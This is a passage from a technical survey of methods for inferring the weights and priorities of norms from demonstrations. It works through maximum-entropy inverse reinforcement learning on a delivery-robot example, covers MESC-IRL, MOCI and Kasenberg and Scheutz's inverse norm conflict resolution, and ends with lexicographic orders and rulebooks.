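$$\frac{\partial^2 \ell}{\partial w_i \, \partial w_j} = -\text{Cov}_w(v_i, v_j)$$

Along any direction $u$ in the space of weights, the second derivative is therefore $-\text{Var}_w(u \cdot v)$. A variance is never negative, so the log-likelihood never curves upward, which means that it is concave. A climber who can find no way up has reached the highest point and not just a local peak. (Ziebart and colleagues and Snoswell and colleagues call the function "convex", but it is the negative of the log-likelihood that is convex.)

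The maximum may still be a flat ridge instead of a single point. This happens if some combination $u \cdot v$ has the same value on every possible trajectory. For example, if two norms have identical violation costs on every trajectory, the data determine the sum of their weights but not how to divide it between them.

The proof assumes that the violation vectors are fixed, which is true if the observer computes each norm's violation cost separately and applies the weights afterward. If one breach could count against either of two norms, and the observer counted it against the one with the lower weight, the cost would be $\min(w_1, w_2)$. The violation vector would then change when the other weight became the lower one. The log-likelihood could have several peaks, and the fitted weights could depend on the starting point. Gleave and Toyer add that a reward that is not linear in its parameters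 also loses the maximum-entropy justification, although such models appear to work well in practice.

### The delivery robot's weights

The delivery robot's ten trips have a mean violation vector of (0.5, 2.1). At zero weights, the three routes are equally likely under the model, so the expected violation vector is (1, 1.33). The gradient is therefore (0.5, −0.77), which raises $w_1$ and pushes $w_2$ below zero. Weights can't be negative, so the observer resets $w_2$ to zero, an operation called projection. The table shows the search with a step size of 1.

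| Steps taken | $w_1$ | $w_2$ | Expected steps on grass | Expected steps late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.68 | 1.83 |
| 2 | 0.68 | 0 | 0.58 | 1.99 |
| 5 | 0.81 | 0 | 0.51 | 2.10 |
| At the maximum | 1.50 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 2.10 |

At first, being late seems not to matter to the robot, because it is late more often than it would be if it chose at random. But as $w_1$ rises, the model begins to attribute the lateness to avoiding the grass. After five steps, the model predicts very slightly more lateness than the robot shows, and $w_2$ starts to rise. A norm's gradient therefore depends on all the other weights, and the gradient's initial sign does not show whether the norm matters.

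The maximum has an exact solution here. The robot took route C three times as often as A and route B twice as often as C, and the model reproduces these ratios if

$$e^{w_1 - w_2} = 3, \qquad e^{w_1 - 2w_2} = 2$$

Taking logarithms and subtracting gives $w_2 = \ln 1.5 \approx 0.41$ and $w_1 = \ln 4.5 \approx 1.50$. The exponential terms for the three routes are then 4/81, 24/81 and 12/81, which normalize to the observed shares of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3. The match is exact because only these shares produce the observed averages. With 20 routes and two norms, the model would usually match only the averages.

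When the averages match, the fitted model has the same average cost as the robot, $0.5w_1 + 2.1w_2$, whatever the robot's true weights are. Ziebart and colleagues take this result from Abbeel and Ng. If projection holds a weight at zero, the model breaks that norm no more than the robot does, so its average cost is still no higher than the robot's under any non-negative true weights.

This guarantee covers an agent that chooses routes at random with the fitted probabilities, but not a planner that minimizes cost under the inferred weights. With weights of (1.50, 0.41), such a planner always takes route B and arrives three steps late. If the true weights were 1 each, its cost would be 3, compared with an average of 2.6 for the robot it learned from. Snoswell and colleagues note a related mismatch in their own work, where the model describes a policy that changes over time but researchers usually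 apply the learned reward to a policy that does not. They find that this often works, but do not yet know when it should.

### Computing the expected violations

Three routes are easy to list, but larger problems need the product automaton. The backward recursion of the previous section gives $Z_t(x)$ and the probability $\pi_t(a \mid x)$ of each action in each joint state. A forward pass then follows these probabilities from the start. Let $D_t(x)$ be the probability that the model is in joint state $x$ at time $t$. In a deterministic environment,

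$$D_0(x_0) = 1, \qquad D_{t+1}(x') = \sum_{(x,a) \to x'} D_t(x) \, \pi_t(a \mid x)$$

where the sum covers every state and action that lead to $x'$. If $c_i(x,a)$ is the unweighted violation cost of norm $i$ on that step, then

$$E_w[v_i] = \sum_t \sum_{x,a} D_t(x) \, \pi_t(a \mid x) \, c_i(x,a)$$

plus any expected cost charged at the end of the trip. One backward and one forward pass give the whole gradient, however many trajectories the observer has. The observer repeats both passes after each change in the weights.

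In the three-step example with the norm against two grass steps in a row, the weight was $\ln 4$, or about 1.39. Under the model, a trip starts on the grass with probability 0.416 and stays there with probability 0.135, so the expected violation on the second step is 0.056. The third step adds the same amount, for a total of 0.112. If a demonstrator averaged 0.2 violations per trip, more than the model's 0.112, gradient ascent would lower the weight from 1.39 to 0.86.

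Errors in these expectations lead directly to errors in the weights. Snoswell and colleagues compared their exact passes with Ziebart's two older approximations on a slippery grid. The demonstrations had a log-likelihood of −133 under the reward fitted with the exact passes, compared with −336 and −365 under the rewards fitted with the approximations.

Plain gradient ascent can be slow. In the delivery example, it needs about 400 more steps after the fifth to bring the weights within 0.01 of the maximum. The three violation vectors lie almost on a straight line, so raising both weights together, $w_1$ by about 1.7 times as much as $w_2$, barely changes the likelihood. Snoswell and colleagues use L-BFGS-B, a standard method that estimates the curvature as it goes and accepts lower bounds on the weights, so it needs no separate projection. Ziebart and colleagues use exponentiated gradient descent,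 which multiplies each weight by a factor instead of adding to it. This keeps positive weights positive, but the search can't start at zero.

### When there are few demonstrations

The same near-flat direction makes the delivery robot's weights very sensitive to chance. One different trip out of ten changes them a great deal:

| Trips by A, B and C | $w_1$ | $w_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 6, 3 (observed) | 1.50 | 0.41 |
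| 2, 6, 2 | 0.64 | 0 |
| 1, 5, 4 | 2.55 | 1.16 |

The ten trips are only weak evidence that the robot gives any weight to its deadline. With $w_2$ fixed at zero and $w_1 = 0.83$, their likelihood is 97 percent of the maximum. With 1,000 trips in the same proportions, this ratio would be under 4 percent, and the observer could be fairly confident that lateness has some weight.

Regularization is the usual remedy for small samples. It subtracts a penalty for large weights from the log-likelihood, so that a norm needs real evidence to gain weight. Ziebart and colleagues cite a result by Dudík and Schapire that gives one such penalty a clear meaning. Suppose the observer trusts each observed average only to within a tolerance $\varepsilon_i$. The maximum-entropy problem then leads to

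$$\max_{w \ge 0} \;\; \ell(w) - \sum_i \varepsilon_i w_i$$

This is called an $\ell_1$ penalty. A norm now gains weight only if the model's expected violation cost exceeds the observed one by more than $\varepsilon_i$. In the delivery example, the standard errors of the averages are about 0.2 steps for grass and 0.4 for lateness. Setting each tolerance to one standard error gives weights of (0.47, 0), and even a tolerance of 0.01 on both averages would reduce the deadline's weight to zero.

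The penalty is also equivalent to a prior, a probability distribution that the observer assigns to the weights before seeing any data. With ten trips, a tolerance of 0.2 corresponds to an exponential prior with a mean of 0.5. A quadratic penalty, which corresponds to a bell-shaped prior, shrinks large weights more and small ones less, and usually doesn't reduce positive weights to exactly zero. It also makes the maximum unique. If two norms always have the same violation cost, a quadratic penalty splits the weight equally between them, whereas an $\ell_1$ penalty with equal tolerances is the same however the weight is split.

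Regularization is necessary if the demonstrator never breaks a norm that it could have broken under the model. The observed average is then zero and the expected one is always positive, so without it the weight rises without limit. If the delivery robot took route B every time, an exponential prior with mean 0.5 would keep $w_1$ finite, at 1.72 after ten trips, 3.93 after 100 and 6.22 after 1,000. These values depend on the prior and the number of trips as much as on the robot, so an observer should treat them as a sign that the weight is large, not as a measurement of it.

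Chance in the environment adds another kind of noise. As Snoswell and colleagues gave their method more demonstrations on the slippery grid, its error leveled off above zero, because even an optimal agent reached the goal in only about 82 percent of episodes. When they kept only the successful episodes, the error fell to zero. The same filter would be risky for norms, because discarding every trip with a violation removes deliberate violations along with accidental ones, and the deliberate ones are the evidence that a norm's weight is finite. For random environments, Ziebart and colleagues briefly suggest fitting the model once, running the resulting policy in the environment to get better estimates of the averages, and fitting again. The likelihood for this procedure is not concave, so gradient ascent is no longer guaranteed to avoid false peaks.

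### Learning penalties for states, actions and colors

Glazier and colleagues used this gradient to learn soft constraints in 2021 and extended the tests in *Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations* (Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues, 2022). Their method, MESC-IRL, subtracts a learned penalty $R^R$ from the known task reward. The penalty and the reward are weighted sums of the same features. Because the penalty is subtracted, the gradient with respect to its weights is the expected feature count minus the observed one, as with violation costs.

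Glazier and colleagues used a grid of 81 squares where the agent can move in eight directions. Each move has 92 possible features: one for each square, one for each direction and three for color (blue, green or none). Ten percent of the time, a move fails and the agent makes a random move instead. In the tests of soft constraints, they placed six blue, six green and six penalized squares at random, with the start and the goal at least eight moves apart. They set every penalty to 50 and drew ten sets of 100 demonstrations.

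To decide which penalties count as constraints, they convert each one to a score between 0 and 1:

$$\zeta = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\left(-(R^R - \sigma)/\sigma\right)}$$

Here $\sigma$ is a pooled standard deviation of the rewards with and without constraints. The quantity $\zeta$ is better understood as a measure of how large a penalty is relative to the spread of rewards. Glazier and colleagues call it the probability that a move is forbidden, but it is hard to interpret that way because a penalty of zero scores 0.27.

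They compared MESC-IRL with Scobee and Sastry's method on one grid with hard constraints and no chance events, counting any score of at least 0.6 as a constraint. In the 2021 paper, MESC-IRL did better with few demonstrations and about equally well with more. The 2022 paper reports that MESC-IRL's trajectories were about as close to the demonstrations as those of Scobee and Sastry's method, and concludes that MESC-IRL was on par or better at recovering constraints. Raising the threshold above 0.7 gave fewer false constraints but made the trajectories fit the demonstrations less well. Since the threshold of 0.6 did best on the same grid, the comparison probably makes MESC-IRL look a little better than it is. It still shows that allowing finite penalties reduces accuracy only slightly when the true constraints are absolute.

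On the random grids, false positives fell steeply as the number of demonstrations increased, both with and without chance. The 2021 paper found the same for missed constraints. The 2022 paper no longer counts missed constraints, on the grounds that demonstrations provide no information about squares that no reasonable route approaches.

These tests measure whether the method finds penalties but not whether it estimates their sizes correctly. Every true penalty was 50, so a method that detected constraints but could not tell a serious one from a minor one would have passed. This is the main gap in the tests for an observer who wants to know how much one norm matters relative to another.

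The researchers also tested transfer by learning penalties from 50 demonstrations on one grid and using them as the starting point on a new grid with 50 demonstrations of its own. Over 50 random grids, this led to higher reward, closer agreement with the demonstrations and faster learning than starting from nothing. Transfer depends on attaching the penalty to the right feature. On a single grid, a penalty of 50 on blue predicts the same behavior as separate penalties of 50 on each of the six blue squares, but only the penalty on blue is useful when the colors move. Plain gradient ascent from zero would put most of the penalty on the color, because the gradient for blue is the sum of the gradients for the six squares. If the total penalty on each blue square came to 50, about 43 would be on the color and 7 on the square itself.

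In the 2021 paper, Glazier and colleagues also tried to imitate how people trade off a goal against constraints, using a psychological model in which attention switches at random between the two. In 100 simulated worlds, an agent using this model took shorter paths and incurred lower penalties than one that averaged the action probabilities of a goal-seeking policy and a constrained policy. They left experiments with people to future work.

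MESC-IRL attaches penalties to states, actions and features of single moves, not to temporal formulas. On its own, it could penalize a robot for being on the grass, but not for giving care after the person has withdrawn consent. If a deterministic product automaton tracked this history, each norm's violation cost at each step could serve as a feature, and the same gradient would fit the weights.

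### Demonstrators who differ

A single set of weights can badly misrepresent a mixed group. Suppose one delivery robot always takes route A and another always takes route B, and the observer sees five trips by each without knowing which robot made them. The mean violation vector is (1, 1.5). At zero weights, the model's expected vector is (1, 1.33), so the gradient is zero for the grass norm and negative for the deadline. Neither weight rises, and because the log-likelihood is concave, (0, 0) is the best-fitting single pair of weights. The observer would conclude that neither robot cares about either norm and would predict route C a third of the time, although neither robot ever takes it.

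Shah and colleagues address this problem with a mixture of $K$ types of demonstrator. Each type $k$ has its own weights $w_k$ and makes up a share $\pi_k$ of the group, while all types obey the same hard constraints. Their method, MOCI, alternates between two steps. First, it computes the probability that each trajectory came from each type:

$$r_{i,k} = \frac{\pi_k \, P(\tau_i \mid w_k)}{\sum_j \pi_j \, P(\tau_i \mid w_j)}$$

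Then it sets each share to the average of these probabilities and updates each type's weights by the usual gradient, where trajectory $i$ counts in proportion to $r_{i,k}$. It also searches the states that no demonstrator visited and marks one as forbidden if doing so raises the likelihood by more than a threshold. For the two delivery robots, such a mixture could assign one type a heavy weight on grass and the other a heavy weight on lateness.

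MOCI recovered the main preference of each type of expert from the 20 mixed trajectories of grass-loving and rock-loving experts. On a five-by-five grid, its mean squared error in identifying forbidden states was 0.027, compared with 0.25 for a maximum-likelihood method that takes the reward as known and 0.36 for one based on a neural network. MOCI took 0.69 seconds, and the other two methods took 0.29 and 8.9 seconds, respectively.

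An experiment in the paper's appendix suggests that most of this improvement does not come from the mixture. Shah and colleagues ran MOCI with one type and then with two on 50 random data sets from the two experts.

| Result (mean over 50 data sets) | One type | Two types |
|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood per trajectory | −203.732 | −203.699 |
| Mean squared error on constraints | 0.0267 | 0.0233 |
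| Share of marked states that are truly forbidden | 0.857 | 0.869 |
| Share of forbidden states found | 0.935 | 0.955 |

With one type, the error is already about as low as the headline figure. Shah and colleagues call the gain in likelihood from a second type statistically significant, but over 20 trajectories it is only about 0.7 units of log-likelihood. A second type adds five parameters to the model: four terrain weights and a share. Under the Akaike information criterion, a common rule for comparing models, each added parameter has to raise the log-likelihood by about one unit, so the model with a single type is preferred. In the example of the two delivery robots, by contrast, a second type would raise the log-likelihood by about 0.4 per trip, or 4 over the ten trips.

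The number of types in MOCI must be set in advance, and Shah and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong number can merge distinct behaviors or split one in two. MOCI also infers only hard constraints, so the types differ in their terrain preferences but not in how much weight they give a norm. Giving each type its own norm weights would be a small change to the equations, but Shah and colleagues do not test it.

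With a mixture, the objective is also no longer concave, so different starting weights can lead to different answers. If both types start with the same weights and shares, every trajectory is equally likely to have come from either, so both receive the same gradient and never separate. MOCI therefore starts from random weights. Fitting a mixture also does not always show whether a group is mixed. One type already reproduces the shares of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3 in the original ten deliveries exactly, so a second type could not improve the fit, even if two robots with different weights had made the trips.

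## Kasenberg and Scheutz's inverse norm conflict resolution

Fitting weights to whole trajectories requires summing over every trajectory the demonstrator could have taken. Kasenberg and Scheutz's 2018 algorithm, inverse norm conflict resolution, avoids that sum by comparing policies one decision at a time. The observer builds one policy from the demonstrations and another from a trial set of weights, then adjusts the weights to make the two policies as similar as possible. One of the methods they consider closest to theirs, published by Saitake and Arai in 2016, also learns how a demonstrator weighs several objectives, but it represents the objectives as reward functions, whereas Kasenberg and Scheutz use temporal-logic formulas.

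### From trajectories to an observed policy

The observer first works out which joint state of the product automaton the demonstrator was in at each step. To do this, the observer takes the lowest-cost series of keep-or-suspend choices from the 2017 paper's running list and reads the automaton states off that series. This is called lifting the trajectory, and it happens once, before the search for weights begins.

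Lifting can assign an action to a joint state other than the one from which the demonstrator acted. Kasenberg and Scheutz's demonstrator is a planner that recomputes, after each new event, which earlier steps to treat as suspended, and then acts from the resulting joint state. The observer sees the whole trip and may arrive at a different series of suspensions, and therefore at different joint states.

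Next, the observer lists the permissible actions $A^*(s)$ for each joint state $s$. If the demonstrator visited $s$, these are the actions it took there at least once. If it never did, they are all the available actions. The observed policy chooses among them with equal probability:

$$\pi^o(a \mid s) = \begin{cases} 1/|A^*(s)| & \text{if } a \in A^*(s) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The shares are equal because Kasenberg and Scheutz assume an optimal demonstrator. Any action it took must then have been one of the best available, and their planner picks at random among equally good actions.

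This is reasonable for a planner, but not for a demonstrator who makes mistakes. Someone who takes the right turn 99 times and the wrong one once has the same observed policy as someone who takes each turn 50 times. Even the planner could cause this problem, because its basic form takes a random action with a small probability to make sure that it keeps visiting every state its norms require, and each of these actions would count as permissible. Kasenberg and Scheutz found that, in every domain they tried, they could restrict the planner's choices further and do without the random actions.

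The observer can also miss a permissible action. If two actions are equally good and the demonstrator has visited the joint state only twice, there is an even chance that it took the same action both times. The observed policy then assigns the other action zero probability.

### The Boltzmann policy and the objective

The second policy comes from the weights. Let $v_w(s,a)$ be the expected violation vector of an agent that takes action $a$ in joint state $s$ and then follows the best policy for the weights $w$. The Boltzmann policy is

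$$\pi_w(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp(-\beta \, w \cdot v_w(s,a))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(-\beta \, w \cdot v_w(s,a'))}$$

This is the per-action model, in which the agent may err now but plans as if it will never err again. Kasenberg and Scheutz use it to approximate the optimal policy, not to explain how people make mistakes. The optimal policy's probabilities jump when the weights cross a threshold, so it usually has no useful gradient. It also gives some actions a probability of zero, which would make the comparison with the observed policy undefined. The Boltzmann policy avoids both problems and gets arbitrarily close to the optimal policy as $\beta$ increases.

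They compare the two policies by relative entropy, also called Kullback-Leibler divergence. In a joint state $s$, it is

$$C_w(s) = \sum_a \pi^o(a \mid s) \ln \frac{\pi^o(a \mid s)}{\pi_w(a \mid s)}$$

This is zero if the policies agree and grows as the Boltzmann policy gives less probability to the permissible actions. The objective adds it up along the path that the observed policy would take:

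$$\text{Obj}(w) = E_{\pi^o}\left[ \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \, C_w(s_t) \right]$$

In joint states that the demonstrator never visited, the observed policy is uniform over all actions only because there is no data. If these states counted, the algorithm would search for weights that made the agent indifferent in them. The sensible rule is to set $C_w$ to zero in these states. As written, the paper sets it to zero in the states that do occur in the trajectories, but this must be a slip, since it would leave nothing to minimize.

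### How this relates to maximum likelihood

The relative entropy splits into two parts:

$$C_w(s) = \sum_a \pi^o(a \mid s) \ln \pi^o(a \mid s) - \sum_a \pi^o(a \mid s) \ln \pi_w(a \mid s)$$

Only the second part depends on the weights, so minimizing $C_w$ is the same as maximizing the expected log-probability of the demonstrator's actions. If $\pi^o$ contained the actual frequency of each action, and each state counted as often as the demonstrator visited it, minimizing $C_w$ would give the maximum-likelihood estimate of the weights under the per-action model.

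The algorithm changes both of these quantities. It replaces the observed visits with the expected discounted number of visits under the observed policy. When outcomes depend on chance, a few unlucky slips distort the expected visits less than the observed ones, because the expected visits come from the known transition probabilities.

Replacing the frequencies with equal shares is harder to justify for data that the planner didn't generate. The delivery robot took route A once, route B six times and route C three times. If it chooses among all three at one fork, the observed policy gives each route a probability of one third. The probabilities would be the same if the robot had taken route A eight times and the others once each.

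With weights that sum to one, the model fits the true frequencies exactly at $\beta = 1.91$ and $w = (0.79, 0.21)$, so a step on the grass counts 3.7 times as much as a step of lateness. At the same $\beta$, the equal shares give $w = (0.61, 0.39)$, which lowers the ratio to about 1.5.

$\beta$ also matters more here than in the likelihood of whole trajectories, where the observer could fix it at 1 and let the weights grow or shrink to match the demonstrator's randomness. Because the weights must now sum to one, the observer has to choose $\beta$ in advance. At $\beta = 150$, the value in the published test, the delivery robot's weights come out at about $(0.67, 0.33)$ whether the observer uses the true frequencies or equal shares. Routes B and C have the same violation cost at those weights. With $\beta$ this high, the model is nearly deterministic, so it can account for the robot using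 both routes only if their costs are tied, and how often the robot uses each has little effect on the weights.

A fixed total also prevents the observer from concluding that the demonstrator gives no weight to any of its norms, unless the list contains norms that cancel each other out.

### The approximate gradient

For each joint state, Kasenberg and Scheutz use the gradient

$$\tilde{\nabla}_w C_w(s) = \beta \left( \sum_a \pi^o(a \mid s) \, v_w(s,a) - \sum_a \pi_w(a \mid s) \, v_w(s,a) \right)$$

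It compares observed with expected violations, as the exact gradient for whole trajectories does.

After each step, the observer projects the weights back onto the set of non-negative weights that sum to one. The projection subtracts the same amount from every weight and sets any negative results to zero, with the amount chosen so that the total is one. For example, it turns $(0.7, 0.5, -0.1)$ into $(0.6, 0.4, 0)$. An irrelevant norm can therefore end up with a weight of exactly zero.

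Kasenberg and Scheutz call the gradient approximate because it treats $v_w$ as fixed, although new weights can change which policy is best and therefore the expected violations. They report that the approximation works well in practice. This makes sense mathematically because the optimal cost is the lowest value of $w \cdot v$ over all policies. While the same policy stays optimal, $v_w$ does not change, so the omitted term is zero and the gradient of $C_w$ is exact. At weights where two policies with different violations tie, the optimal cost has a kink, and the ordinary gradient may not exist.

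A more practical source of error is that the algorithm doesn't fully recompute the optimal costs for each new set of weights. To save time, it does only one round of cost updates between weight changes, so the costs lag slightly behind the weights.

The larger problem is that the search can now stop at a local maximum that isn't the global one. When the observer scores whole trajectories, the cost of an observed trip is linear in the weights, and the log-likelihood is concave. In the per-action model, the cost of an observed action includes the best continuation, which depends on the weights. This cost is therefore a minimum of several linear functions. The log-likelihood includes its negative, which is convex, so the proof of concavity no longer works.

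The delivery robot can illustrate this. Suppose that route C branches off first and that routes A and B separate later. The robot makes five trips by A and five by B, and never takes C. At the first fork, it compares C's cost, $w_1 + w_2 = 1$, with the lower of $2w_1$ and $3w_2$. With $\beta = 1$ and no discounting, the fit looks like this:

| Weights (grass, deadline) | Mean log-likelihood per trip | |
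|---|---|---|
| (0.44, 0.56) | −1.41 | lower peak |
| (0.60, 0.40) | −1.49 | dip between the peaks |
| (0.81, 0.19) | −1.33 | higher peak |

The dip is at the weights that make routes A and B equally costly. Those weights would explain why the robot uses both routes, but each would then cost 1.2, and the robot should have preferred C. Moving away from the dip in either direction lowers the cost of one of the two later routes, which explains why the robot passed C by.

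A search that starts from equal weights ends at the lower peak, where the deadline matters slightly more than the grass. At the higher peak, the grass matters about four times as much as the deadline. An observer using the 2018 algorithm should therefore start it from several sets of weights and compare the results. The trajectory-level model has a single peak for the same trips, at $(0.65, 0.35)$.

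### The grid-world test

Kasenberg and Scheutz tested the algorithm on a three-by-three grid. The agent starts in the bottom left corner. The top left corner is a "good" cell, and the cell between these two corners is "bad". Each move succeeds 80 percent of the time and otherwise takes the agent in one of the other three directions. If a move would take the agent off the grid, the agent stays where it is.

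The demonstrator had two norms, G goodCell ("always be in the good cell") with weight $w_1$ and G ¬badCell ("never be in the bad cell") with weight $w_2$. They conflict because the direct route to the good cell goes through the bad one. The agent's behavior depends on the ratio of the weights and changes at three thresholds:

- If $w_2$ is less than about 1.82 times $w_1$, the agent goes straight up through the bad cell.
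- Between 1.82 and 9.5 times, it goes around through the center cell, where a slip can still take it into the bad cell.
- Between 9.5 and 14 times, it takes the long way up the right-hand side.
- Above 14 times, it gives up on the good cell and only avoids the bad one.

A rough calculation explains the last threshold. An agent in the good cell stays there by pushing against the wall, but about one move in 15 slips down into the bad cell. Each step in the good cell therefore saves $w_1$ but risks about $w_2/15$, so staying there stops being worthwhile when $w_2/w_1$ reaches about 15.

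The researchers picked one pair of weights from each of the four regimes and had their own planner produce ten episodes of ten steps. They then gave the algorithm the two real norms and two distractors, G ¬goodCell with weight $w_3$ and G badCell with weight $w_4$. They set $\beta$ to 150 and the step size to 0.00001, and ran the search until the values settled or it reached 10,000 iterations. The third column below gives the thresholds as values of $w_1$ for an agent with only the two real norms.

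| Regime | Behavior | Range of $w_1$ | True $(w_1, w_2)$ | Recovered $(w_1, w_2, w_3, w_4)$ | Policy recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | through the bad cell | above 0.355 | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.668, 0.332, 0, 0) | yes |
| 2 | through the center | 0.095 to 0.355 | (0.25, 0.75) | (0.324, 0.673, 0.002, 0) | yes |
| 3 | up the right-hand side | 0.067 to 0.095 | (0.08, 0.92) | (0.082, 0.898, 0, 0.019) | yes |
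| 4 | ignores the good cell | below 0.067 | (0.06, 0.94) | (0, 0.934, 0.066, 0) | not in every cell |

In the first three regimes, the recovered weights produced exactly the demonstrator's policy, and the distractors received almost no weight. In regime 1, the policy was correct even in the bottom right cell, where the algorithm had no data on the demonstrator's actions.

Of these three successes, regime 3 is much better evidence than regime 1. In regime 1, any $w_1$ above 0.355 produces the same behavior, so a number drawn at random between 0 and 1 would be in that range 65 percent of the time. The recovered ratio of $w_2$ to $w_1$ was about 0.5, when the true ratio was 1. In regime 3, the algorithm found a value in a range that covers only 3 percent of the possible values.

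Kasenberg and Scheutz do not expect to recover the exact weights, since the observer can infer them only from behavior. They expect more varied demonstrations to give more accurate weights, and suggest that an observer could invent new dilemmas and watch what the demonstrator does.

#### What went wrong in regime 4

In regime 4, the algorithm gave no weight to the good cell's norm and a weight of 0.066 to the opposite norm, which is to stay out of the good cell. The resulting policy was wrong in some cells. Kasenberg and Scheutz suspect that their choice of $\beta$ caused these errors. Raising $\beta$ generally improved their results, though it also meant smaller steps and slower convergence. They do not report a run with a higher $\beta$ for this regime.

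Their explanation is plausible. An agent that stays on the right-hand side is in danger only if it slips left twice in a row, which has a probability of about $(1/15)^2$, or 0.004. If the risks of two actions differ by that much, their violation costs differ by about 0.004. Even at $\beta = 150$, this makes the safer action less than twice as likely as the other. An optimal agent would always take the safer action, so the Boltzmann policy approximates the optimal one poorly in this case.

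However, a higher $\beta$ might not correct the sign of the preference. The demonstrator wanted to be in the good cell but stayed away because of the risk next to it, whereas the inferred weights describe an agent that wants to stay out of the good cell regardless of that risk. The two behave much alike on this grid. If someone moved the good cell to the opposite corner from the bad one, the demonstrator would go there and stay, while an agent with the inferred weights would still avoid it. Kasenberg and Scheutz want weights that help an agent act well in new norm conflicts, so this error is more serious than a few wrong moves on the original grid would suggest. They did not test the recovered weights in a new environment.

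### What the test leaves out

The demonstrations came from the researchers' own planner, which minimizes the same violation cost that the algorithm assumes. The planner never chose a wrong action, and both it and the observer had the transition probabilities. The test therefore shows that the algorithm can largely invert the planner, but not how well it would do with people, who make mistakes and may not count violations by the time step. The paper reports only one set of demonstrations for each regime, so it's unclear how much the results depend on chance.

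The test also did not involve memory, although handling memory was the main reason for using temporal logic. All four norms have the form "always p". With a two-state automaton for each norm, the product has 9 × 2⁴ = 144 joint states. But an automaton that reaches "broken" can never accept the trajectory, so the agent has to suspend the norm before that happens and uses only the nine joint states in which every automaton is intact. A reward for each cell could have expressed the same preferences. Kasenberg and Scheutz concede this about the examples in their 2017 paper, where they expect that inverse reinforcement learning would recover suitable rewards, probably faster.

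The observer also had the correct norms from the start, along with only two wrong ones. Kasenberg planned to combine the algorithm with the 2017 search for formulas, so that an observer could learn the norms and their weights together. The earlier results suggest that this would be difficult. In one of the 2017 tests, a cleaning robot followed the norm G ((X vacuum) U roomClean), which roughly means that it must keep vacuuming until the room is clean. The world had only 77 states and five actions, but the search took about nine hours on average when it scored the robot's actions. In all 20 runs it proposed "always have a clean room" instead of the robot's actual norm. The proposed norm is simpler and leads to the same behavior in that world. A joint search would also have to fit weights for every set of formulas it considered.

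Kasenberg and Scheutz stress running time more than any other limitation. It grows exponentially with the number of norms, which they say makes the method impractical on real systems. Wrong candidate norms increase it as much as real ones do, because the algorithm has to track a norm before it can give it a weight of zero.

The group's later work went in other directions. Kasenberg's list of publications up to 2019 contains no newer version of the algorithm. In the 2019 work on the shopping robot, Kasenberg and colleagues set the rules' weights and priorities themselves. Their study with people asked participants to judge the robot's explanations and did not test inferred weights. Kasenberg, Thielstrom and Scheutz, in *Generating Explanations for Temporal Logic Planner Decisions*, still describe the planner as impractical for nontrivial domains. However, according to Scheutz and Little, the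 group also developed a way to find a minimal set of norms along with their best weights.

Scheutz and Little's method keeps something very close to the list of permissible actions but drops the weights. If the experts always take the same action in a state, the learner treats it as obligatory. If they take different actions, it treats those as permissible and all others as forbidden. In a simulated supermarket, this learner was faster than the standard methods used for comparison and broke no norms. But it assumes that the experts never break a norm and that every action succeeds, and it cannot represent how much one norm matters compared with another.

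## Learning a priority order instead of weights

Scheutz and Little's learner has no record of which norm should give way in a conflict. A priority order adds that information without any weights. It ranks the norms, and the highest-ranked norm on which two trajectories have different violation costs decides between them. If the norms are numbered from the highest rank down, trajectory $\tau$ is better than $\tau'$ when there is a norm $k$ such that

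$$\text{Viol}_k(\tau) < \text{Viol}_k(\tau') \quad \text{and} \quad \text{Viol}_j(\tau) = \text{Viol}_j(\tau') \;\text{ for every } j < k$$

A priority order is also called lexicographic because dictionaries sort words the same way, using the second letter only when the first letters match.

The delivery robot has two norms, so there are two possible priority orders. Route B is best if keeping off the grass ranks first, however late the parcel arrives, and route A is best if the deadline ranks first. Route C isn't best under either order, because in each case another route does better on the top norm. If the norms have weights instead, route C has the lowest cost whenever $w_1$ lies between $w_2$ and $2w_2$. The robot took route C on three of its ten trips, and an observer who assumes a priority order has to treat all three as mistakes.

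When outcomes depend on chance, the order applies to expected values. In *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022) define the best policies in stages. For norms, the first stage keeps only the policies with the lowest expected violation cost on the top norm, the second chooses among those by the next norm, and so on. Even a very small difference in risk on a higher norm then outweighs any difference on the lower ones. With weights of 40,000 on injuries and 200 on damage, the vacuum robot would accept guaranteed damage only to avoid an injury risk above 0.5 percent. With injuries at the top of a strict order, it would accept the damage to avoid a risk of one in a billion. Skalse and colleagues therefore allow a tolerance at each stage, so policies close enough to the best also reach the next stage.

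### Rulebooks and mixed schemes

A designer may not want to rank every pair of norms. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes a more flexible system, used for self-driving cars at nuTonomy. A rulebook is a set of rules in which one rule may rank above another, two may rank equally, or two may be left unranked relative to each other. Trajectory $x$ is at least as good as $y$ if, for every rule on which $x$ does worse, $x$ does better on some higher-ranked rule. If the rulebook ranks all its rules in a single order without ties, this is the lexicographic comparison.

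One of their examples has a car with an obstacle ahead and four possible trajectories:

| Trajectory | Obstacle blocks the car | Car leaves its lane | Car gets too close to the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | yes | no | yes |
| b | no | no | yes |
| c | no | yes | no |
| d (longer than c) | no | yes | no |

The rulebook ranks the rule against getting blocked highest and the preference for short paths lowest, but it doesn't rank lane keeping against clearance. Trajectories b, c and d are then all better than a, and c is better than d, but b is not comparable with c or d. Censi and colleagues regard such gaps as an advantage, because engineers can decide details that the specification's writers don't care about. Someone can also close the gap later. Ranking lane keeping above clearance makes b the best trajectory, and the opposite ranking makes c the best.

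Gaps in the priority order are less useful to an observer. If the delivery robot's rulebook left its two norms unranked, none of the three routes would be better than any other, so the observer couldn't use the rulebook to predict which one the robot would take.

Giving the two norms equal rank would not help either, because a rulebook never trades one equal-ranked rule against another. To settle these cases, Censi and colleagues let designers merge equal-ranked rules into one, for example by adding them up with positive weights. They prove that merging never reverses a strict preference the rulebook already contained. The same is true of adding a priority between two rules or a new rule at the bottom.

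Reyes Castro and colleagues' planner combines a priority order with weights by using weighted sums within each rank. Kasenberg and colleagues used the same scheme for their shopping robot. They ranked the rule against shoplifting above the rule to leave with everything, and each rank held only one rule, so the weights had no effect. The robot bought the glasses and left the watch.

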